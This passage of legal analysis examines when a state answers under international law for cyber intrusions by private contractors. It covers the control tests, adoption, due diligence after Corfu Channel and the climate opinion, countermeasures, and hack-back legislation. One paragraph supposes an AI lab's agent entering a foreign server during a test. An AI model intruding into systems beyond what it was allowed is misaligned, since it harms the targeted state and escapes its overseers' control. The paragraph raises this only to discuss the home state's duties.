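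Germany's slightly different wording requires control over "a specific cyber operation or set of cyber operations". A general relationship between the state and the company is therefore not enough, but B might be able to treat a connected campaign as one unit. Germany adds that the state need not have detailed insight into, or influence over, every part of the operation, especially the technical parts. An officer in the shared operations room could therefore have enough control without understanding the malware.

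Many other governments, including Japan, France, Canada, Switzerland, Sweden and Poland, repeat the language of Article 8 without saying how much control it requires. The United States in 2012 and Britain in 2022 confirmed that there is a threshold but did not specify it. The United States referred to "a sufficient degree of control", and Britain to "the requisite degree of direction or control". Japan is especially cautious. It calls the articles on attribution a "useful reference", and warns elsewhere in its position that whether each of the ILC Articles reflects customary law needs close examination.

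Romania's position leaves more room for the overall control test than most states' positions do. It refers to the case law of the International Court of Justice and of "various international courts and tribunals" to determine the degree of control, and these could include the ICTY. Russia says that a state is responsible for individuals under its control, but that in cyberspace it may be hard to tell whether someone acts under that control or only with the state's acquiescence. It therefore wants states to be legally required to substantiate their accusations, a proposal more concerned with proof than with the test for control.

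The two largest regional texts leave the test for attribution less settled than Brazil does. The African Union accepts the customary rules "subject to the emergence of specific rules of attribution", as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *State responsibility*, which allows for a different test later. The EU and its members published a common understanding in November 2024. Chen and colleagues cite it as support for applying Articles 8 and 11 to cyber operations, but for effective control they cite only Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway.

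Shrivastava counts more support for the traditional test, listing twelve governments that affirm effective control or instructions under Article 8, including Australia, Japan and Britain. But those three only repeat or closely paraphrase Article 8, which is better evidence that they accept the article than that they have chosen a threshold. When a government repeats Article 8 without comment, effective control is probably the default test, because the International Court of Justice reads the article that way. The government can still argue for a looser test when it is the victim. Governments that hire contractors and are also targeted by other countries' contractors have a reason to keep that option.

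### Whether effective control lets states escape

Critics of effective control start from the principle, which hardly anyone rejects, that a state should not escape responsibility by having private people do what its officials may not. The United States said in 2012 that the rules exist so that states cannot hide behind "putatively private actors". The International Court of Justice also accepts that a state cannot avoid responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence is fictitious.

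The critics argue that a state can get most of what it wants from an intrusion without ordering or controlling it. It can pay and equip hackers, let them know what it wants and collect the results. Chen and colleagues cite scholars who think that governments deliberately keep their involvement below the effective control threshold for this reason. A state would find it easy to stay below the threshold where contractors break in first and look for a government buyer afterwards, as American prosecutors say the Chinese company i-Soon sometimes did.

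The critics also argue that victims can seldom prove control even when it exists. The effective control test applies to a particular operation, and the home state usually holds the evidence, such as orders, chat messages and duty rosters. Shrivastava writes that no claimant has ever satisfied the test before the International Court of Justice, and that claimants have rarely done so elsewhere. Because the critics also hold that a state can benefit from an intrusion without controlling it, they conclude that states can use proxies at little legal risk.

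The argument's second premise is its strongest, since modern governments clearly can benefit from hackers they do not command. It is less clear whether this calls for a looser test, because benefiting from an act, or even making it easier, is different from doing it. The United States was responsible for arming the contras but not for the murders they committed. B could likewise hold A responsible for any breach that A committed by equipping the contractor, but it could not treat each of the contractor's intrusions as A's own.

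The premise about proof is a stronger argument for using evidence better than for adopting a new test. Courts already make allowances when only one state has access to the facts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice encouraged liberal use of circumstantial evidence because Britain could not investigate on Albania's territory. Shrivastava points out that the evidence still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and that in the Srebrenica case the court demanded fully conclusive evidence because the charge was so grave. The court might accept less for an ordinary intrusion, though its standards have not been consistent.

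A looser control test can sometimes make little difference, as in the hack of the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review essay, uses the hack as its main example in criticising the law's attribution requirements as unclear and unrealistic. The FBI warned the committee in September 2015 that hackers linked to the Russian government had entered its systems, but the United States did not formally accuse Russia until October 2016 or announce sanctions until late December. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russian military intelligence had released the stolen data. A military intelligence service is a state organ, so on that finding the United States did not need to prove that Russia controlled a proxy.

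The essay attributes much of the delay to fear of escalation, negotiations over Syria and the approaching election. The control test might have mattered for one step, the transfer of the emails to WikiLeaks, because in early December officials still lacked specific intelligence that the Russian government had directed the hackers to make it. The essay's proposals concern deterrence more than control. It recommends that governments announce red lines for attacks on public infrastructure, publish benchmarks for attribution and use trade measures in response.

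Two other proposals would change the test. One would apply the overall control test to cyber operations. Chen and colleagues accept that this might suit covert and indirect state involvement better, and that it could become a special rule for cyberspace if enough states adopted it in practice and regarded it as law, but they think it is too early to say this has happened. They also doubt that it would solve the problem, since many hacker groups are too loosely organised for the test, and some help a state out of shared ideology, without any chain of command.

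Peter Stockburger went further in 2017, suggesting that a "control and capabilities" test might be emerging. As Shrivastava describes it, the injured state would rely on circumstances such as where the group and the accused state are located, whether they share motives, the group's technical abilities and how much influence the accused state has over it. Stockburger's main evidence was three American accusations against North Korea, Russia and Iran.

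Shrivastava replies that the United States has since reaffirmed the ordinary rule on direction or control, and that Brazil and Finland have expressly denied that a special rule exists. He also objects to basing customary law mainly on the practice of one powerful state. The accusations may show how governments decide whom to blame, but they are weak evidence that governments believe the law of attribution has changed.

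His other objection is that looser tests make false blame more likely. Private groups can increasingly afford serious cyber operations, so an advanced intrusion from A's territory is not necessarily A's work. This is a strong objection to Stockburger's test. In a country with a large security industry and a quarrel with B, many local hackers would have the right location, motive and skill, and outsiders could imitate them by routing an attack through A or copying their methods. CCDCOE notes that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state itself commits a wrongful act, even if its mistake was reasonable.

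The objection is weaker against the overall control test, which still requires proof that the government supported the group and helped to plan or coordinate its work. An outsider cannot fake that relationship as easily as a location or a style of attack. The bigger problem is that the test would make A responsible for intrusions it neither wanted nor knew about, such as the one into the hospital. Someone who thinks A accepted that risk when it set up the operations room will find this fair, but the International Court of Justice did not, and its view remains the law that B would have to argue from.

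### Adoption after the fact

A state can also become responsible for a private act it had no part in. Under Article 11, conduct is the state's own "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, which the International Court of Justice divided into two phases in its 1980 judgment.

In the first phase, militants stormed the embassy and took its staff hostage. The court did not treat the seizure as Iran's act at that stage, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and to end the seizure. The second phase began when Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy and repeatedly endorsed it. The court held that from then on the continuing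 occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of the Iranian state, because the government had made them part of its own policy.

The International Law Commission says that a state's adoption of someone else's conduct must be clear and unequivocal, although the state can show it through actions as well as words. A state can also adopt only part of the conduct. In the Tehran case, it made no difference whether adoption applied retroactively, because Iran was already responsible for the earlier period on another ground. The Commission sees good reason to apply an adoption retroactively if it is unequivocal and unqualified. This matters for cyber operations because many end before ministers learn of them. A state can decide to maintain a hostage-taking or a hidden back door while it continues, but a completed theft of files can become the state's act only if the adoption applies retroactively.

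Suppose again that the contractor breaks into a network in B without A's involvement and leaves a back door. If A's president announces that the access will stay in place until B releases a prisoner, the case closely resembles Tehran. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. If A's intelligence service starts using the back door itself, B does not need Article 11 to attribute that use to A, because the service is a state organ.

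If one of A's ministers calls the contractor's staff patriots and says that B got what it deserved, A has approved of the intrusion without accepting it as its own. The International Law Commission notes that governments often approve of conduct in general terms during international disputes without assuming responsibility for it. A government can also accept responsibility for an act that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets. The ICTY would give public approval somewhat more weight, at least for individuals acting alone, but approval alone would still not satisfy Article 11.

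A government's silence about a company's intrusion, or its profiting from the result, is weak evidence that it has adopted the act as its own. When Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, Israel's foreign minister called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied Argentina's charge that her government was complicit. Israel then put Eichmann on trial. The International Law Commission says only that this "may" be an example of adoption, even though the government held the prisoner. A government that says nothing about an intrusion and perhaps reads some of the stolen files has done much less to adopt it.

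Ireland takes a broader view, saying that a state adopts a cyber operation when it "essentially takes ownership" of it, and that acts of "support, approval and/or acquiescence" might show this. If acquiescence alone were enough, a home state that stayed silent after B complained might become responsible for the intrusion. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement of a clear and unequivocal act, or with the view of Chen and colleagues that the acceptance must be explicit and come from the highest level of government. Ireland may mean only that acquiescence can help prove, along with other evidence, that a state has taken ownership.

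A's refusal to prosecute the contractor is not adoption either, because A can refuse without declaring the intrusion its own. Prosecutors may lack evidence, the conduct may not be a crime under A's law, or the government may not want to help B. B may still have a claim about the refusal itself, but it would concern what A owed B as the contractor's home state.

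## What the home state owes when the intrusion is not its own act

If B cannot attribute the contractor's intrusion to A, it may still hold A responsible for what A's own police, regulators and ministers failed to do about it. That claim rests on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory. The intrusion remains a private act, and B attributes to A only the inaction of people who are clearly part of A's government, so B does not have to prove that A ordered or controlled the intrusion.

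Some governments argued before the International Court of Justice that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court answered that states have a duty to regulate those companies and are responsible for any failure to do so. In such a case, it said, the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise".

If the intrusion were A's own act, A would have to end it and repair all the injury it caused. If A only failed to act, B can demand that A act now and can claim compensation for the damage that followed from the failure. The court requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the failure and the damage. If the contractor disables a hospital's records on Monday and B tells A on Wednesday, A's inaction may have prolonged the outage but did not cause its first two days.

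### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading authority for the duty is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav officer, said he had seen the ships loading mines, but the court did not think his testimony proved so serious a charge, and it never determined who laid the mines.

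The court still held Albania responsible for the explosions, by eleven votes to five, because it concluded that Albania had known about the mines. Albania's control of its own waters did not by itself prove that knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But a state in that position cannot just reply that it knows nothing, and must, up to a point, explain what its own inquiries have found.

The evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying was circumstantial. Albania had watched the channel so closely that its coastal guns fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The court also sent experts, who had a small blacked-out ship pass a lookout post on a moonless night in January 1949. Observers at the post saw and heard it. The minelayers would have spent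 at least two hours in the area and come within about 500 metres of the shore. Judge Zoričić was not persuaded, because nobody knew the date of the minelaying, the weather that night, or how the lookouts would have interpreted passing ships.

Given that knowledge, Albania should have warned shipping. The court based this duty on considerations of humanity, the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow the use of its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". It accepted that a general warning might have been impossible if someone had laid the mines only the night before. But a lookout reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Albanian authorities did nothing.

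The obligation about territory is the part that lawyers apply to cyber operations. A similar rule appeared earlier in the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, which concerned fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States. The tribunal said that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state.

The facts of Corfu Channel help B less. Few governments watch their networks as closely as Albania watched that strait, and a contractor's traffic can look much like anyone else's. The mines also endangered lives and shipping. If the contractor only stole files, B could hardly appeal to considerations of humanity or freedom of navigation, and would have to rely only on the obligation about territory.

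### What B would have to show

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* states the principle as two rules, which Jensen and Watts quote in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (2017). Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. Many of the government statements reproduced in CCDCOE's *Due diligence* contain the same elements but differ in the details.

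B has to show that A knew about the operation or, in the view of most governments that accept the duty, that A should have known. Norway says a state is more likely to be one that should have known if the intruder used well-known, easily detected malware than if the malware was sophisticated and new. New Zealand, which is not convinced that the duty exists, would require actual knowledge. Ireland accepts that it can be enough that a state should have known, but notes that states disagree about when it is enough. Knowledge is especially hard to prove against a country through which an attacker only routed its traffic. Bannelier-Christakis's *Illegal Cyber Operations and the Concept of 'Positive Obligations' of States* describes this problem as difficult if not impossible to overcome.

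The victim state can solve much of this problem by notifying the home state. In an example from Austria's position paper, criminals in state A encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry and demand a ransom. B traces the attack to A's territory but cannot clearly attribute it to A. B notifies A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria says that A has breached its duty by responding this way.

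The operation must also come from A's territory or pass through it, a requirement that does not quite match the idea of a home state. The Dutch position covers both people and servers in a country, so if a contractor in A works through rented machines in a third country, both A and the third country may have a duty to B. But if the contractor is only registered in A, and its staff and machines are elsewhere, A can say that nobody used its territory. Ireland's wording would give B a better argument, because it also covers people within a state's jurisdiction.

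According to CCDCOE, the manual's commentary extends the duty to private operations if the consequences are serious. Without that extension, the requirement that the operation affect B's rights might exclude them, since only states can violate sovereignty. One way to apply the duty to a private intrusion is to ask whether it would have violated B's rights if A had carried it out. The answer depends on which view of sovereignty one takes. On the British view, quietly copying a company's files would violate no right of B's, so A would have no duty to stop it.

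The harm must also be serious. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, while the Netherlands and the Czech Republic say the harm need not be physical. The Czech statement mentions serious consequences for hospitals. The contractor that broke into a hospital in B to practise a new technique would therefore have caused serious enough harm if it disrupted patients' care. The security firm that copied some files and damaged nothing probably would not have.

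Finally, A must have failed to do something feasible. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so A does not breach it if it makes a proper effort that fails. Estonia lists possible measures, including warning the injured state, sharing data, investigating, prosecuting and accepting help. Austria considers informing the injured state the minimum, whereas Italy says a state should share information but has no general obligation to do so. The African Union and many others adjust the duty to each state's means.

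Governments are wary of turning this into a duty to prevent every attack. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic and Norway deny that a state must monitor everything on its networks. Norway also sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland goes a little further and expects a state to take reasonable preventive steps once it is aware of an identifiable risk that someone within its jurisdiction intends to carry out a harmful operation.

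Suppose B gives A the addresses of the contractor's servers on Tuesday, while the contractor is still inside the hospital's network. If A's police obtain a warrant and shut the servers down on Thursday, A has probably done enough, even if the hospital lost its records on Wednesday. If A's ministry replies that it does not discuss private companies, A has breached the duty. If B says nothing until the contractor has left the network, A is probably not in breach unless A should have noticed the operation on its own.

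It is harder to say whether A breaches its duty by refusing to prosecute the contractor afterwards. Rule 7 is about ending an operation, and this one is over. But the jurists in the Tellini case thought that a state must also pursue, arrest and try the criminal, and Estonia includes prosecution in its list. B's complaint would be stronger if the contractor was likely to intrude again, because A would then be ignoring a risk it knew about.

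### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

All this assumes that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace, which several governments do not accept. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on voluntary norms. Under norm 13(c), states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. Read literally, the norm might not cover a private hack, because such a hack is not normally an internationally wrongful act. Elsewhere the experts wrote, in softer terms, that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts.

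According to a 2021 report by a later group of experts, the norm creates an expectation that a state will do what it reasonably can to stop such activity. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies whether this should be a voluntary expectation or a binding obligation as one of the main points of contention among states. The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum, took over the discussion of information security in March 2026, but Chatham House, a British think tank, expects limited progress there on states' accountability for proxies.

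Britain argues that states' description of the norm as voluntary and non-binding shows there is not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule for cyberspace. Israel argues that the duty developed in environmental law, where a government typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. It regards the help that national incident-response teams give each other as voluntary cooperation. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. Yet in the same statement it used the language of obligation, saying that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it.

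Other governments neither accept nor deny the duty. New Zealand is "not yet convinced", and Singapore wants more clarity on its scope. Canada says that it is still studying the matter and that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule. Chatham House groups Canada and New Zealand with the governments that do not consider the duty customary law, but their own statements leave the question more open.

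The supporters of a binding duty of due diligence are more numerous and include the African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. Chatham House finds that most states with published positions treat due diligence as binding, and that the EU does the same in its common position. Some of the support is less firm than a count suggests. For example, CCDCOE counts Australia as a supporter, but Australia said only that a state "should" take reasonable steps.

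Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. Sweden treats the Corfu Channel rule as a general rule about the use of territory, including for cyber operations. On that view, nobody needs to show separate state practice for them, and a voluntary norm cannot cancel an existing obligation. This is a good answer to Britain, since governments have already agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, but not to the United States, which doubts that the general obligation exists.

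Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that even without a special rule for cyberspace, a patchwork of existing protective duties requires states to behave diligently. Human rights law is one possible source of these duties. It would help B if the contractor endangered patients, but probably less if it took a company's price list.

The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to report on it. In her first report, dated March 2026, she acknowledges a lack of clarity, according to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. The UN General Assembly's legal committee was due to start discussing the report on 26 October 2026, and Ridings has asked governments for examples of their practice for her next one. B is therefore unlikely to get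 a settled answer soon.

### Whether the climate opinion reaches cyber operations

The climate opinion addresses private companies more fully than Corfu Channel does. The International Court of Justice drew on Corfu Channel and the Trail Smelter award to explain the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. A diligent state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and these must cover private operators as well as public ones. A state must do more if it has greater resources or if the harm is more likely or more serious. It is not diligent if it disregards plausible indications of a risk.

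The court's reasoning about attribution applies readily to cyber operations. It depends only on the state having a duty to regulate, whether the company emits carbon or breaks into servers. If A has such a duty and neglects it, B can rely on that neglect.

Whether A has such a duty at all is much less certain. The court based the duty on the climate treaties and customary environmental law, and it called the standard stringent partly because the science of climate risk is well established. No comparable evidence exists for the risk that a given security firm will break into foreign networks. In a lecture, Ridings asks whether the court allowed for a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular obligations. Norway and Costa Rica already favour something like the general obligation. Norway applies the duty to hazardous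 activities of any kind, and Costa Rica says the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm covers non-physical harm, including harm caused through computers.

Israel's comparison with a power plant is the obvious objection to extending the opinion. The objection is persuasive for anonymous hackers, whom a government may be unable to find, let alone regulate, but it is weaker for a company. A knows where the contractor's office is and can inspect it, fine the company or make it apply for a licence, as it could with a power plant.

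If an AI lab's agent enters a server in state B during a test, the lab's home state, A, owes B little under the Tallinn rules until it knows or should know about the intrusion. By then the test may be over. Under a duty modelled on the climate opinion, B could ask whether A had any rules for testing such agents, whether anyone enforced them, and whether officials had ignored earlier incidents. A might be in breach even if nobody in its government knew about the test. B would still have to show a risk of significant harm and ask a court to extend the opinion beyond the environment.

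### Whether a binding duty would mean more retaliation

Jensen and Watts acknowledge that the duty appeals to injured states. Without it, a state cannot take countermeasures in response to an attack it cannot attribute. In their example, one state stirs up violence in another through servers in a third country. The victim cannot tell who is responsible, but it can see where the servers are. With a binding duty, the victim can tell the third country to stop the operation, and can take countermeasures against that country if it does nothing.

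They worry that this would make countermeasures too common. Officials who get used to choosing which obligation to breach may come to respect international law less. Two states could take repeated countermeasures against each other. If the duty grew to include monitoring, many poorer states would be in breach because they could not afford the monitoring. Powerful states might put their money into acting alone and lose interest in joint institutions. The real attacker could move to servers in another country.

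Some of these worries depend on how demanding the duty is. Most of the governments that affirm it in detail do not require general monitoring, and they adjust the duty to each state's capacity. These limits protect poorer states from much of what Jensen and Watts fear, though not from a powerful neighbour that exaggerates what they could have done.

The argument that pressure falls on the wrong target is strong when a country merely hosts a server that somebody else misused, but weaker for the contractor's home state. A's police, unlike B's, can search the contractor's office. Pressure on A therefore falls on the government best placed to stop the attacker rather than on a bystander.

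There is little evidence either way on whether respect for the law would suffer. Jensen and Watts acknowledge that the effect is unclear and needs more study. Chatham House reports that no state has explicitly tied a public accusation over a cyber operation to a violation of international law, and that states do not typically describe their responses as countermeasures. So wide support for the duty has not led to many visible countermeasures. This is weak reassurance, because governments often respond covertly.

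Estonia argues that without the duty, injured states would be defenceless against malicious activity from other countries' territory. That is a reason to want the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule exists. The argument is still a fair reply to the prediction that the duty would make retaliation more common. Without the duty, B might exaggerate its evidence that A controlled the contractor, or retaliate in secret. The duty gives B a reason to notify A and let A deal with the problem. Jensen and Watts have a stronger objection, which is that the duty is vague. As long as nobody knows how much harm or knowledge triggers the duty, A and B can both sincerely believe that the other is breaking the law.

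### What the injured state may do

B's options depend on whether the intrusion was A's own unlawful act, whether A only failed in its diligence, or whether neither is true.

| Response | The intrusion is A's unlawful act | Only A's diligence failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countermeasures against A | Yes, to make A stop and repair the injury | Yes, if the duty binds A, to make A do what it neglected | No |
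| Plea of necessity | Only in grave and imminent peril | Only in grave and imminent peril | Only in grave and imminent peril |
| Prosecution of the contractor's staff | Yes, subject to any immunity | Yes | Yes |

B needs no legal finding to take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as making a diplomatic protest, expelling diplomats or recalling its ambassador. Lawyers call these steps retorsion.

Jensen and Watts set out the conditions for countermeasures. B must first demand that A comply. The measures must not involve force, must be proportionate, and should be temporary and reversible. Their purpose must be to make A comply, not to punish it. For example, B might suspend payments it owes A under a treaty and resume them once A has dealt with the contractor. France, Switzerland and Denmark expressly accept countermeasures for a failure of diligence, and the Czech Republic contemplates a response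 under the law of state responsibility if the violation is manifest. France adds that such a failure is never sufficient ground for using force.

Suppose B wants to disable the contractor's servers in A. Jensen and Watts say that a state must direct its countermeasures at another state, not at independent private actors. Chatham House cites scholars who think B could act against the contractor directly, as long as the measure affects the legal interests of the state in breach. Disabling the servers would affect at least A's interest in its territory. Whether B may do this is unsettled, as is whether it could hire a company to do it.

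The plea of necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. It does not depend on attribution or on any failure by A. Switzerland, Japan and the EU are among those that accept it for cyber operations. If the contractor's malware were about to cut power to B's hospitals and A could not be reached in time, B might be able to disable the server controlling the malware, but it could not use the plea to recover copied files.

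Corfu Channel also limits how states may collect their own evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes. Britain said it had to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's own failures as extenuating circumstances. It said a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. If B's police broke into the contractor's servers to collect evidence, A would cite this passage.

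B can prosecute the contractor's staff under its own criminal law whether or not A did anything wrong. The main difficulty is that they are in A, which may decline to hand them over. B could also sue A in an international court, but only if A has accepted the court's jurisdiction. According to Chatham House, no state has yet brought an international case about a cyber operation.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

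If B takes countermeasures against A by mistake, B has broken the law, however reasonable the mistake. Jensen and Watts note that international law does not specify how much evidence a state needs before it acts. Suppose B suspends its treaty payments to A and later discovers that hackers in a third country had taken over the contractor's machines. If A had neither carried out the intrusion nor neglected its duty, B has breached the treaty without an excuse and owes A reparation.

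If B relies on due diligence, it no longer has to be right about who gave the contractor its orders, but it does have to be right about what A knew, how serious the harm was and what A could have done. It also has to be right that due diligence binds states in cyberspace. If a court later decided otherwise, B's countermeasures would have been unlawful even if all its facts were correct. B should take that possibility especially seriously if A is the United States, Britain or Israel, since all three have publicly declined to recognise the duty as binding.

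The injured state can reduce its legal risk by sending the home state a detailed notice with the addresses, times and malware involved. The notice is evidence of what the home state knew and when. It can also serve as the demand required before countermeasures, provided that the home state has a realistic chance to respond. If the injured state instead relies on necessity, it has less time to give notice and is responsible if the peril did not meet the conditions for that plea. It avoids this risk by using only retorsion, which consists of unfriendly but lawful acts.

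## Whether a government that permits hack-back answers for it

A government can also legalize private intrusions, hoping that companies will defend themselves where the police cannot. Suppose state A passes a law allowing its companies to hack back, and one of them enters a server in state B. State A has done more than fail to stop the intrusion, although it did not order it.

The fullest argument that A is responsible comes from two supporters of hack-back. Garrie and Reeves (2015), in *So You’re Telling Me There’s A Chance*, wanted the United States to let companies respond to state-sponsored attacks, and they accepted that it would then answer for what the companies did. If their reasoning is extended to private attackers as well, it has three premises:

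1. Responding to a wrong committed from abroad is a governmental power.
2. A law that licenses companies to respond delegates this power to them.
3. When a company uses delegated governmental power, its acts are the state's acts.

It follows that authorised hack-back is state conduct.

The third premise restates Article 5 and is sound. Garrie and Reeves make it slightly too favourable to governments, because they think a state is not responsible for acts its legislation did not authorise. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for such acts if the company was acting in its public capacity. Tight limits in the statute would therefore protect A less than Garrie and Reeves suggest.

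### Whether responding is a job for governments

The first premise is true of some responses. Only states may take countermeasures, and searching a suspect's computer for evidence is police work. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* describes hacking back to recover stolen data as closer to the work of law enforcement or the military than to that of the private sector.

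Couzigou goes further in *Hacking-Back by Non-State Actors and the Rule of Law*, arguing that citizens accept the state's rule in return for protection, which gives the state a monopoly on providing security. Her closest analogy for hack-back is hot pursuit, a coastal state's right to chase a foreign ship that has broken its laws. Only warships, military aircraft and other marked government craft may do this, and they must stop when the ship reaches another country's territorial sea. By that analogy, even A's government could not pursue a thief into computers in B.

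But people also respond to wrongs without using any public power, as when a shopkeeper grabs back a stolen bag in the street. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access to computers, though under its explanatory report, self-defence can sometimes justify such access. Couzigou knows of no party that has read the convention as permitting hack-back, but the explanatory report still treats online self-defence as something a private person might do.

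The first premise is therefore too broad. It holds when a company takes a countermeasure or searches for evidence, but it is doubtful when the company only wants its own property back.

### What the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill would have granted

The main objection to the argument is to its second premise. A law that merely lifts a criminal penalty permits the company to act but doesn't give it public power. The best text for testing this objection is the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a bill that Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in the U.S. Congress. Graves reintroduced it, almost unchanged, as the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019). Neither version received a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address*.

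The bill would have amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. Its central clause would have made active cyber defence "a defense to a criminal prosecution". A company could have used this legal defence if it was the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" and entered the attacker's computer to gather information for one of three purposes: establishing who was responsible and telling the authorities, disrupting continuing activity against its own network, or monitoring the attacker to improve its defences.

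Unlike a police warrant to enter a house, the bill did not oblige anyone to let the company in, and an American whose computer the company entered could still sue it for damages. The government would not have chosen the defenders either, since any qualifying victim could use the defence. In these respects the bill resembles an ordinary law of self-defence, which the International Law Commission considers insufficient for Article 5.

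Two details favour the other reading. Collecting evidence for the police is closer to a public task than protecting one's own network. The clause is also headed "Active cyber defense measures not a violation", which suggests that Congress would have been approving the conduct and not just excusing it. Neither detail is strong evidence. Bringing evidence to the police does not make a witness a police officer, and one of the bill's findings is that defenders should take "extreme caution" to avoid breaking other countries' laws, which would be a strange warning to give people acting abroad on the government's behalf.

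Rosenzweig, in *International law and private actor active cyber defensive measures*, explains why the warning was necessary. A change in American law does not change the law of the country where the server is, and an American company that hacks back will almost certainly break that law. He also thinks customary international law, so far as any exists on the subject, probably discourages private self-help "outside the framework of state-sponsored action".

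The best reply to the objection comes from naval history. Governments used to issue letters of marque, which allowed private ships to seize an enemy's merchant shipping in wartime, or to hunt down a pirate who had attacked them in peacetime. These letters were also permissions in form, but it would be odd to call a privateer's war purely private. States abolished the practice in 1856. The comparison does not fit the American bill well, because a government issued each letter to a particular ship.

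Article 5 fits Couzigou's own proposal much better. She would have states license a few expert companies for a limited time, and other victims could hack back only through them. She says these companies would fall outside Articles 4, 5 and 8 because they would keep some freedom of action, so they, not the state, would be liable for excessive harm. In her view, the state would answer only for granting a licence carelessly. But a company can make all its own decisions and still come under Article 5. If providing security is the state's monopoly, as she argues, licensing selected companies to provide it looks very much like delegation.

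A 2013 amendment in Singapore, since repealed according to Couzigou, let the government issue certificates authorising people to access computers to counter threats to national security or critical infrastructure. Certificate holders were immune from prosecution. Because officials chose the holders and the purpose was national, the holders' intrusions would have been much easier to attribute to the state than those of a company using the American defence.

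Even under the American bill, A would still be responsible for its law, although the intrusion would remain the company's act. A's parliament is a state organ, so the statute is an act of A. Couzigou argues that a state can breach its duty of due diligence by allowing hack-backs that cause serious damage abroad. If A and B are both parties to the cybercrime convention, B could also complain that A had legalised conduct the convention requires it to punish.

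### When officials review the plan

A second part of the bill created a different risk for the United States. It required a company to notify an FBI-led task force, and wait for an acknowledgement, before entering anyone's computer. In a two-year pilot, a company could also submit its plan for review, and the FBI could suggest changes to make the plan lawful and improve it technically.

Legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in *Would the United States Be Responsible for Private Hacking?* (Just Security, 2017) that this FBI review would make the company's intrusions American acts under Article 8. The FBI would be shaping each operation, which she thought was enough to meet even the effective control test. Foreign governments could then take countermeasures against the United States, such as hacking U.S. government computers or suspending treaty commitments.

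The text of the bill supports Eichensehr only in part. The review was voluntary, and the company could ignore the advice. Schmitt and Watts understand effective control to mean that the state decides which specific operations the group will carry out and has the authority to approve or refuse them. Eichensehr relied on a summary of the bill that seemed to suggest an FBI veto, but the bill contains none. The FBI had no deadline for its acknowledgement, so it could have held up an operation by not replying. That is the closest the bill comes to a veto, and it falls short of running the operation.

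Her conclusion is more convincing if, for example, the FBI rewrote a company's plan and the company carried out the new version, because B could then fairly say that American officials had directed the intrusion. Couzigou's licensed companies would act with much less state direction, since they would report to the state without asking its approval each time. A government that reviews every operation has a better chance of preventing reckless ones, but it also takes on more responsibility for those that go ahead.

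### The American programme of 2026

The American government openly accepted that responsibility on 12 August 2026, when President Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), creating a programme in which vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. *White House Establishes Program*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, connects the programme to a March cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks.

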